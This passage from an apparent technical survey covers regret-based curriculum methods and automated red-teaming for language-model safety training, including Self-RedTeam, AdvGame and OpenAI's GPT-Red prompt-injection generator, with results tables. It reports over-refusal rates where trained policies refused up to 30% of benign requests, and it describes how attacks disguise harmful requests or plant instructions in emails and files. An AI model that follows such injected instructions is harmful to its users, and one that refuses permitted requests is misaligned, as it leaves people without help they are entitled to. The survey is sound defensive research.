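- Both sides reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge.
- An equilibrium exists. This holds for games with finitely many strategies, but continuous games need further conditions.
- For the stronger guarantee, rewards separate success from failure, and one policy can succeed everywhere.

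### Estimating regret without the best policy

Nobody knows the best possible policy in a complex environment, as *TRACED* (2025) notes, so practical methods have to estimate regret.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second student called the antagonist. Both students attempt each level several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the main student's average return. The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase this number, while the main student learns to reduce it. An impossible level scores zero because both students fail. If the environment rewards speed, the estimate is highest on the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the main student doesn't, so difficulty rises in small steps. But the estimate is only as good as the antagonist, and training a good one takes a lot of compute. Jiang (2023) reports in *Learning Curricula in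 Open-Ended Worlds* that PAIRED often exploited differences between the two students in a car-racing simulator, producing simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random instead of training a teacher. It estimates the student's regret on each level and stores those with the highest estimates for further training. It replays high-scoring levels more often, with some preference for levels it hasn't used recently, since their scores may be out of date. Both of its usual estimates rely on a value network, which predicts the student's future reward at each step. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceed the prediction, counting shortfalls as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the average prediction from the highest return the student has earned on the level. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021)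 proves that training on random levels as well as replayed ones makes the equilibrium guarantee approximate, and that the approximation improves as the share of random levels falls. A version called Robust PLR therefore updates the student only on replayed levels.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds editing to PLR. ACCEL takes a level that the student has just replayed, makes a few random changes such as adding or removing a wall, and lets the student attempt the edited level without learning from it. If the positive value loss is high enough, the edited level joins the store and may be edited again later. Starting from empty rooms, this process built up complex mazes. Averaged over the middle half of results, ACCEL's students solved nearly all the test mazes, compared with under 80% for PLR.

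Editing and keeping levels in this way closely resembles eva's prompt rewriting, since both methods change examples with high estimated regret and reuse the results. But ACCEL estimates an edited level's regret before the student trains on it, whereas eva's basic version trains on rewritten prompts without this check. The check matters because a small edit can have a large effect. Parker-Holder and colleagues assume that similar levels have similar regret. Moving one wall usually changes a maze only slightly, but it can block the only route. Rewriting a prompt can change it much more, as eva's fourth rewrite of the transaction-manager request did.

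*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) brings the two approaches closer by using a language model as the teacher. The student is a separate agent that plays Craftax, a survival game, and the language model writes program code for new versions of the game. Each new version starts from a level that the student wins at least half the time and whose existing rewrites, if any, are all still too hard. Unlike eva's rewriter, the language model receives the student's success rates on the level and on individual skills. The student's average return was 17% higher than with the strongest alternative. The success rate could be misleading because the student tended to ignore a new level's goal and collect easy rewards instead, which made the level look too hard. Mitsides and colleagues added a large bonus for reaching the goal so that the success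 rate would measure ability.

### Evidence from PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on mazes that people had designed, with 50 attempts per maze for each method. PAIRED's students solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another difficult maze in 18%. Students trained with a return-minimizing teacher solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and students trained on random levels solved neither maze.

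They also had several students attempt each level once and estimated regret as the group's best return minus its average, which is the same form as eva's gap. Students trained with this estimate did better on difficult mazes than those with random or return-minimizing teachers, but worse than those trained with the original estimate. The comparison with eva is loose because eva samples several responses from one policy instead of training several policies.

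Another variation made the teacher fill in the grid square by square. Students solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the teacher initially produced mostly impossible mazes. Both students would have failed these, so regret would have been zero and the teacher would have had nothing to learn from. A language-model generator that starts by writing mostly flawed problems could get stuck the same way.

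In later work, training a teacher was less effective than selecting from randomly generated levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse reward, because the teacher makes a long series of choices before it gets any signal of whether the level was useful. A generator that writes a long problem and gets one score at the end has a similar difficulty.

### When the largest regret cannot be reduced

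A minimax-regret student has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but that regret can still be large. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stop early in that case. In one example, the goal is at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze, and the student cannot see which arm is correct. It earns +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, while a policy that happened to pick the correct arm would earn 1, so the regret is 1 however long the student trains. Ordinary mazes in the same collection have a regret of at most 0.9, so the regret-maximizing teacher keeps choosing T-mazes and the student never learns to solve the ordinary ones.

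In a more extreme example, the student must pull the correct one of 64 levers. The reward is +1 or −1 when the student can see the answer and +10 or −10 when the answer is hidden. Guessing a hidden answer earns −9.7 on average and the best possible result is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, even a student that always pulls the wrong lever has a regret of only 2. Beukman and colleagues gave Robust PLR the exact regret to rule out estimation errors. It trained the student almost entirely on problems with hidden answers, and the student then failed when it could see the answer.

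Their alternative, ReMiDi, works in stages:

1. Train the teacher and student until they reach, or approximately reach, an equilibrium.
2. Fix the student's behavior in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher used.
3. Remove those levels and any others that look identical to the student, and repeat the process on the rest.

In theory, each stage preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi's student guessed when the answer was hidden and was always right when it was visible. In a simulated walking task that included some levels where the robot could not know the correct action, a four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with Robust PLR. Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, and they note that stagnation has seldom been a major problem in earlier benchmarks.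 ReMiDi also requires information about which situations can arise on which levels, which is often impractical to obtain.

Preference data could produce a similar problem. Suppose users ask for a wedding toast without saying whether it should be funny or sincere, and half want each. A toast in the right tone scores 9 and one in the wrong tone scores 3, so the policy averages 6 whichever it writes. More practice on this prompt cannot remove the regret of 3, although asking the user which tone they want might help. A generator that targets high regret would write more prompts with missing information. The problem applies to labels from people with different tastes. With a fixed reward model that takes only the prompt and response as input, the policy has no hidden preference to guess.

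### What common estimates actually measure

If regret estimates worked well, PLR and ACCEL would store levels that the student can still learn from. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Regrets* with JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot uses distance readings to steer around obstacles. They selected 2,500 levels on which the robot's success rate, p, was spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compared each regret estimate with learnability, p(1 − p).

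Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that it also favored many levels the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is the value network, which can't predict reward accurately because the robot sees too little of its surroundings.

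The levels each method stored during training show the same weakness. These figures are averages over training and three runs, and the highest possible learnability is 0.25.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% |
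| Selected directly for learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

By this measure, the regret-based stores were hardly more useful than random levels. The last row is for Sampling For Learnability (SFL), Rutherford and colleagues' own method. For JaxNav, SFL generates 5,000 random levels after every 50 updates, measures the student's success rate on each, and trains on the 100 with the highest learnability.

Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with training on random levels by testing each student ten times on each of 10,000 new solvable levels. They then retested each student on the levels where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first test wouldn't count against it. With one robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but SFL did better on the hardest ones. With four robots sharing a space, PLR and ACCEL failed to beat random levels, and SFL beat all three. In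 Minigrid, a simpler maze environment, SFL again did better on the hardest levels, but the methods were about equal on mazes with few walls.

In the single-robot test, SFL's advantage did not come from extra computing time. A full SFL run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for a run on random levels, and Rutherford and colleagues shortened SFL's training so that it used no more time than ACCEL. A simulator that can run thousands of levels in parallel measures success quickly. Measuring a language model's success requires generating several full responses to every candidate prompt, so the same approach would take relatively more computing time.

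Regret itself may still be a good target despite these results. Rutherford and colleagues also tested an oracle that used normally unavailable information to consider only solvable levels. It scored each level 1 − p, which is close to true regret when only success matters, and did as well as SFL. When unsolvable levels were included, the same score did badly because it favored them. This supports the earlier point that rewarding a generator for failure is safe only with a reliable check that each problem has an answer.

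Rutherford and colleagues then tried other ways of scoring levels, all of which gave zero to levels the student always solved or never solved. XLand-Minigrid is a grid world with changing rules and goals.

| Score for partly solved levels | JaxNav | XLand-Minigrid |
|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | Strong | Strong |
| Highest for the hardest levels | About as good as p(1 − p) | Poor |
| The same for all levels | Worse than p(1 − p), better than PLR and ACCEL | Worse than p(1 − p), better than PLR |
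| Highest for the easiest levels | Much worse than p(1 − p) | Closest to p(1 − p) |

Excluding mastered and hopeless levels evidently provides much of the benefit. Favoring moderate difficulty adds some more and is the most reliable choice across the two environments. The best target needn't be exactly 50%, since a score that peaked at a success rate of 60% did best among those tested on JaxNav.

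### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

In a simple maze, a program can find the shortest path and calculate the best achievable reward from it. No program can calculate the best achievable reward for most prompts, so eva uses the best response in its sample instead, which normally underestimates regret. If responses to the improvable prompt in the earlier example scored between 0.2 and 0.6, with an average of 0.4, the best-minus-average gap would be 0.2 instead of the true 0.5. An answer from a stronger model could give a better estimate, as PAIRED's antagonist does, but a developer would need access to such a model.

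The error is greatest on prompts that the policy almost always fails. If each response is either right or wrong and a correct answer exists, the true regret is 1 − p. The table compares this regret with learnability and with the average gap between the best and mean scores in a sample of six responses.

| Success rate | True regret | Average gap, six responses | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
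| 1% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The gap is close to true regret on prompts that the policy gets right at least half the time, but it falls to zero on solvable prompts that the policy never gets right, where regret is highest. For right-or-wrong rewards, the gap is identical to Absolute Zero's reward for the generator. Learnability is also zero on these unsolved prompts, and *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* criticizes it for giving them no credit. Their regret is high, so skipping them can be sensible only because they give no training signal.

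Errors in the reward model can also look like regret. Suppose six responses are equally good, but the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best response will score about 2.5 points above the worst on average. If the errors on another prompt are twice as large, its average gap will also double, and eva will be twice as likely to rewrite it. Sampling more responses widens the gap, to an average of about 3.9 points with 25 responses. Training the language model cannot remove these random errors, so the generator may keep returning to the prompts that the reward model scores least reliably.

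eva does have one advantage over PLR here. Maximum Monte Carlo depends on a value network's predictions, whereas eva averages rewards from actual responses. Rutherford and colleagues' results therefore don't show that eva's gap would fail in the same way. For rewards that aren't simply right or wrong, they suggest using the variance of rewards in place of learnability. But variance was one of the weaker signals in Ye and colleagues' comparison, well behind the reward gaps.

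Language-model training also gives little reason to expect an equilibrium. Ye and colleagues claim only that the policy at a local equilibrium has the smallest worst-case regret among similar policies. eva's rewriter only follows fixed instructions, and R-Zero trains its two models in short alternating periods. R-Zero's game isn't zero-sum, because its generator's reward is highest when answers are evenly divided, not when the policy's reward is lowest. Alternating updates can also cycle. A generator might focus on geometry until the policy gets better at it and worse at algebra, then switch to algebra until the policy gets worse at geometry.

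Even a policy that met every assumption would have a guarantee only about its worst prompts. Suppose there are five kinds of prompt, each with a best possible score of 100. One policy scores 75 on all of them, and another scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. The steady policy has a maximum regret of 25 and the uneven one 100, so minimax regret favors the steady policy. But the uneven policy has the higher average, 80 compared with 75, and if only 1% of users' prompts were of the fifth kind, its average in use would be 99. Regret theory does not account for how often each kind of prompt occurs, so it cannot show that a generator will produce a policy with good average performance for users. Mitsides and colleagues keep a fifth of training in the original game partly for this reason, and eva keeps some original prompts in its training sets. By the reasoning in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment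 Design*, including original prompts weakens the worst-case guarantee, but it keeps some of the training on prompts like those people write.

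## Generating adversarial prompts for safety training

Focusing on the worst case suits safety training better than most other kinds of preference training, because people who want to misuse a model look for the prompts it handles worst. Red teaming means searching for those prompts before attackers find them. Developers can use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release or to train it further. In training, a generator writes adversarial prompts, which are designed to make the policy respond badly, and the policy is trained to respond well to them.

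Red teaming of language models began as manual work, and Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described its early methods in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the prompts in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. In the reinforcement-learning version, a classifier scored the target model's responses for harm, and that score was the generator's reward. GPO, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the generator and the policy as two players that train against each other. Most of the systems below have the same structure.

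### Why a generator repeats itself

Suppose a generator earns a reward of 1 each time it draws a harmful response, and it can write three kinds of prompt, which succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. If it writes each kind equally often, the average reward is 0.6, and reinforcement learning makes the first kind more common and the third rarer. The average then rises above 0.6, so the second kind becomes rarer too. The reward includes no penalty for repeating the same kind of prompt.

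Perez and colleagues included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but such a penalty only limits the problem. The best generator under it follows a known formula, which Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also use:

new probability of a prompt ∝ original probability × exp(average reward ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the three kinds of prompt would make up 95%, 4.7% and 0.2% of the generator's output. A larger β would keep more variety but would also hold the generator closer to prompts that don't work.

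*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in a generator trained against a fixed policy. GPT-4o sorted the generator's prompts into 35 tactics, and 86% of the prompts used the same one. A policy trained on these prompts would get little practice against the other tactics.

### Rewarding novelty

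One remedy is to reward the generator for variety. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds rewards for novelty to the method of Perez and colleagues. It measures variety by how many word sequences the prompts share and by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures as a penalty. It compares each successful prompt with a pool of earlier successful ones and subtracts more from the reward the closer the match. The penalty grows faster than the similarity, from about 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 to about 0.83 at a similarity of 1, before weighting.

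Like R-Zero's repetition penalty, these measures can miss reworded copies of one idea. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards variety of strategy. It divides adversarial prompts into 120 cells by combining 12 categories of harm with 10 styles, and the generator has to label each prompt it writes with its cell. A prompt in the emptiest cell gets the full novelty reward, and one that makes the overall spread less even gets none. Prompts that fail get half the reward, so the generator still has some incentive to explore.

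DACE's generator used 88% of the cells in the last 15 training steps, compared with 46% for MAGIC, an earlier system without this reward. They differed much less in how evenly they used the cells. The published entropy figures are equivalent to about 32 equally common cells for DACE and about 29 for MAGIC, so DACE's generator evidently reached many more cells but seldom used most of them. DACE's generator also named its own cells, while MAGIC's labels came from annotation after training.

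The prompts' success rates differed more clearly on four models that neither generator had trained against. MAGIC's success rate fell from 44% halfway through training to 14% at the end, below the 33% of an untrained generator. DACE's rose from 63% to 68%. MAGIC's generator had trained against a policy that kept changing, so a changing opponent doesn't guarantee that a generator stays useful. DACE also mixes earlier successful prompts into the policy's training, so the novelty reward may not explain the whole difference.

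By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* that self-play produces varied prompts without any novelty reward. Their evidence is weaker because they measured variety only by the word sequences that prompts share.

### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' own method, Self-RedTeam, changes the opponent by using one model as both generator and policy. Each round works as follows:

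1. A program draws a seed prompt from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful and half benign.
2. Acting as the generator, the model rewrites the seed. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent, or a benign request look suspicious, without changing what the request is for.
3. Acting as the policy, the model answers the rewritten prompt. It cannot see the reasoning behind the rewrite.
4. WildGuard, a safety classifier, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
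5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The policy receives one reward for a harmless response and another for correctly choosing whether to refuse or help. The generator receives the negative of these rewards, so this part of the game is zero-sum. If it reached equilibrium, the minimax argument would guarantee a response to every prompt that the reward model judges safe. But Liu and colleagues also reward correct formatting and preserving the seed's intent, so the complete game isn't exactly zero-sum.

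The benign seeds are included because a policy trained only on harmful prompts could get the maximum reward by refusing everything. *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, by Wang and colleagues, runs this risk because it uses only harmful seeds and gives refusals the maximum reward. Its policies refused about 25% of the safe requests in a test of over-refusal. That rate was lower than those of four other defenses, but without a figure for the original models, it is unclear whether training made over-refusal worse. Tan and colleagues address the problem with a reward of −1 for a harmful response, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a response that is both safe and helpful.

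Self-RedTeam's prompts were 17.8% more diverse by embedding similarity than those from the generator with a fixed opponent. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of its prompts. The effective number of tactics, weighted by how often the generator used each one, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the generator with a fixed opponent.

To test whether the moving opponent also made the policy safer, Liu and colleagues trained a second policy on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Attack success is the percentage of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response, so lower is better. DAN is a set of adversarial prompts that people shared online.

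| Measure | Original model | Fixed prompts | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Attack success, DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

Fixed prompts provided much of the improvement. Self-RedTeam added a further gain on two of the three tests but answered slightly fewer benign requests. Both policies were also trained to imitate the original model's responses to ordinary prompts. Without this imitation training, the AlpacaEval score fell to 21.0 with Self-RedTeam and 22.5 with fixed prompts, so the loss came from the reinforcement learning rather than the generated prompts.

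The abstract claims safety improvements of "up to 95%". This figure appears to come from tests of Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful requests, with no adversarial rewriting, where the rate of harmful responses fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Other gains were much smaller. An automated attacker that could spread its request over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 80% of the time, down from 88%.

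### Separate models and swapped rewards

Paulus and colleagues, most of them at Meta, object to both main features of Self-RedTeam. They argue that a model able to write harmful prompts is necessarily unsafe as a policy, and that a zero-sum reward makes the generator's task too easy. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models:

1. The generator writes two versions of a harmful or benign seed prompt.
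2. The policy writes two responses to each version.
3. A judge checks whether each version keeps the seed's intent.
4. The judge compares the two responses to each version. For a harmful seed, it prefers the better deflection, meaning a response that offers safe information on a related subject. For a benign seed, it prefers the more helpful answer.
5. The judge compares the two versions by looking at the policy's better response to each.
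6. A form of DPO updates the policy on the response pairs and the generator on the prompt pairs.

The intent check stops the generator from succeeding by changing the request. Without it, the generator could replace a request for dangerous instructions with a cooking question, and the helpful answer would count as a success. A version that fails the check can never rank above one that passes. The policy also learns nothing useful from a failed version, because the judge's preference between the two responses is then random.

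Comparing pairs of answers avoids the need for a consistent scoring scale. A judge may find it hard to decide whether an evasive answer deserves a 6 or a 7 for safety, but easier to tell which of two answers is safer.

The swapped reward in step 5 gives AdvGame's generator the policy's goals with the seeds swapped, so the generator is rewarded for a helpful answer on a harmful seed and a deflection on a benign seed. In a zero-sum game, the generator would win whenever the policy did badly by the policy's own standard. Gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer, so the generator could win by finding confusing inputs that break the policy, without making a harmful request look benign or a benign one look harmful.

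The table shows what each rule rewards. The last column applies Self-RedTeam's rule with both rewards set to 1, assuming WildGuard labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal.

| Seed | Policy's response | Zero-sum version of AdvGame | AdvGame's swapped rule | Self-RedTeam's generator reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Generator fails | Generator fails | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | Generator succeeds | Generator succeeds | +2 |
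| Harmful | Gibberish | Generator succeeds | Generator fails | 0 |
| Benign | Helpful answer | Generator fails | Generator fails | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | Generator succeeds | Generator succeeds | 0 |
| Benign | Gibberish | Generator succeeds | Generator fails | −2 |

The objection therefore applies most strongly to a zero-sum game that uses AdvGame's judge. Self-RedTeam is also zero-sum, but its labels give the generator little incentive to produce gibberish. Paulus and colleagues' main experiments don't test the swap separately from AdvGame's other changes, so the swap's contribution is unmeasured.

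### What AdvGame gained and lost

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with Self-RedTeam, using Liu and colleagues' published model for Qwen and training their own for Llama. They scored the safety tests with GPT-4o, which may be why their Self-RedTeam figures differ from Liu and colleagues'. XSTest contains safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

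| Measure | Qwen original | Qwen Self-RedTeam | Qwen AdvGame | Llama original | Llama Self-RedTeam | Llama AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
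| Safe questions answered, XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |

AdvGame reduced attack success more than Self-RedTeam did on every safety test except DAN with Llama. It also kept general ability close to the original level or improved it. The drawback was greatest for Llama, which had answered nearly all of WildJailbreak's benign requests before training but answered only 70% afterward. Llama also answered more XSTest questions than before, so either test of over-refusal alone could have been misleading.

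The Llama comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues report that the Llama model they trained with Self-RedTeam answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's benign requests, compared with 72.8% for the one Paulus and colleagues trained. Llama seems sensitive to training details, since Liu and colleagues' version without private reasoning answered only 52.8%.

AdvGame also resisted two programs that adapt readable prompts to the model under test. Their success rates against Qwen fell from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against a program that searches for unreadable strings of characters, which succeeded 25% of the time against AdvGame and 23% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's generator has to stay close to ordinary language, so its policy isn't trained on such strings.

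A further experiment on Qwen removed one part of the method at a time. The frozen generator learned only to write in the correct format. Normally, running averages of the two models generate the training samples because they change more smoothly than the latest versions.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no AdvGame | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
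| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Frozen generator | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| Latest models write the samples | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

Training the generator helped on WildJailbreak and DAN but made almost no difference on HarmBench. With a frozen generator, the policy still kept 87% of the improvement on WildJailbreak. Pairwise judging and averaging both mattered more than training the generator, and neither changes which weaknesses the generator targets.

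### GPT-Red: a production system

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI generates adversarial prompts for its production models. The generator, also called GPT-Red, focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text into a web page, email or file to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The risk grows as models do more work on their own, because they read more material that their users didn't write.

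The training environments start from ordinary tasks, such as web research and programming, that OpenAI already uses to train its models. Each round has seven steps:

1. A program selects a task and one of several policies to attempt it.
2. It selects a place where an outsider could realistically add text, such as the body of an email, and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts the text, tries it on the policy, and revises it in light of the results.
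4. Programs and language models check the final version. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The policy carries on with its task after the text has been inserted.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the policy pursues the harmful goal. The policy earns a reward for resisting and for completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The checks in step 4 enforce limits that a real attacker would face. GPT-Red may change one tool's output or a few unprotected files, but not the user's instructions or the way the tool works. Some tasks also limit the length of the text or require a particular format. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts needed for the user's task. A smaller set of environments covers conversations that lead towards a harmful request. In these environments, the checks reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have, or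 that already contain the harmful material and only ask the policy to rework it.

Rewarding the policy for finishing its task has the same purpose as benign seeds. A policy that stopped work whenever it read an email would be safe from malicious emails, but it would lose the reward for the task.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared a trained generator with frozen ones, using an internal model as the generator and a small GPT-5-series model as the policy. One frozen generator wrote its attacks without testing them, and another could test and revise them. The policy that faced the trained generator improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to new attacks. The results appear only as a graph, but they agree in direction with AdvGame's.

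The evidence for using several policies is less complete. In preliminary runs with a single policy, generators often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine policies and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the generator had found weaknesses specific to each policy. But the policies were frozen, and there is no comparable measure of variety for a generator trained against one policy, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

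The full version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and, by OpenAI's account, used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI then added its attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and saved the stronger half for testing. They report these results:

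- GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the best case. The groups included the stronger attacks and a whole category of programming tasks left out of its safety training.
- When GPT-Red wrote fresh attacks for scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded.
- None of the attacks that people had written for that competition succeeded, after a manual check overturned one apparent success.
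- On one difficult category of attacks, resistance rose from 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

All of these results come from OpenAI, and no independent replication is known. Replication would be difficult for outside researchers because the training environments and some of the models are internal. OpenAI also doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Comparing releases can't isolate the effect of the final generator, because GPT-5.1 is a much older model and the models from GPT-5.2 onwards trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. GPT-Red also wrote most of the test attacks, which may favor a model trained on its attacks. The human-written attacks are a more independent test, but they date from 2025 and their writers had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

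Wallace and colleagues list over-refusal among the outcomes they measured, but their main results give no figure for it. The figure matters because a model can resist attacks and still refuse many harmless requests. Attacks on AdvGame's Llama policy had low success on two tests, but the policy also failed to answer 30% of WildJailbreak's benign requests.

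## What happened when people wrote prompts against a live model

Dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC) uses paid workers instead of a program such as GPT-Red. The workers write examples that a live model gets wrong, and developers retrain the model on the results between rounds. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used models such as BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which have a few hundred million parameters and choose a label or mark words in a passage instead of writing replies. The scores are therefore out of date, but the designs are still useful. Some of these studies had people write about the same passages with and without a model to beat, and two of them assigned workers to the conditions at random. Such comparisons can show what the live model contributes, which few experiments with automatic generators can do.

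### One round of collection

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe an open platform for this kind of work. Details vary between studies, but a typical round works as follows:

1. A worker reads a short passage and writes a question or statement about it, along with the correct answer.
2. The live model gives its own answer, which the worker sees at once.
3. The worker earns a bonus if the model is wrong and other people confirm that the example is valid.
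4. Those other people check the example, in some studies without seeing the writer's answer.
5. The developers retrain the model on the data collected so far, and the next round starts with the new model.

If the developers skip the last step, the workers face a fixed model throughout.

The experiments covered natural-language inference (NLI), in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, and question answering, in which it marks the words in the passage that answer a question. Suppose an NLI passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work. "The bridge opened in 1932" is easy to classify because it repeats the passage. "Work on the bridge began in the 1920s" also follows, but recognizing this requires subtraction. A worker who saw the model get the first statement right would have a reason to try the second.

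### Adversarial NLI and Beat the AI

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues ran three rounds, giving workers up to five tries per passage in the first and up to ten in the others.

| Round | Live model | Training examples | Confirmed model errors, share of all examples | Median tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 18.3% | 2 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained on round 1 | 45,460 | 8.1% | 4 |
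| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 100,459 | 8.6% | 4 |

The model became harder to fool, although some of the drop in its error rate after the first round came from the change from BERT to RoBERTa. The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell again in that round, to 6.9%.

RoBERTa trained only on earlier datasets scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the test sets from the three rounds. After training on all the new data as well, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. Guessing would score 33%. The starting scores are low partly because each test set contains only examples that had fooled that round's model.

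Data that workers wrote to fool one model also helped another. BERT scored 29.3% on the third test set after training on only the first round of data, and 46.1% after adding the later rounds, in which workers had tried to fool RoBERTa.

Nie and colleagues also replaced some ordinary training examples with the same number of adversarial ones. RoBERTa's score on the first round's development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and its scores on two ordinary NLI datasets changed by at most half a point. They conclude that adversarial data is more efficient. But the ordinary examples came from older datasets with different passages and workers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the live model from the effect of those differences.

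In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied how the strength of the live model affects the data. They collected three sets of question-answering data, one each against BiDAF (an older and weaker model), BERT and RoBERTa. Each set had 10,000 training questions and 2,000 for validation and testing. Workers earned $2 for writing up to five questions that beat the model.

| Live model | Attempts that beat it | Average time per task | Questions another person could answer | People's score on the test questions |
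|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 9.2 minutes | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 12.0 minutes | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 11.4 minutes | 82.6% | 73.7 |

The last column uses F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Questions written against stronger models were also harder for people, and a second person more often could not find an answer to them.

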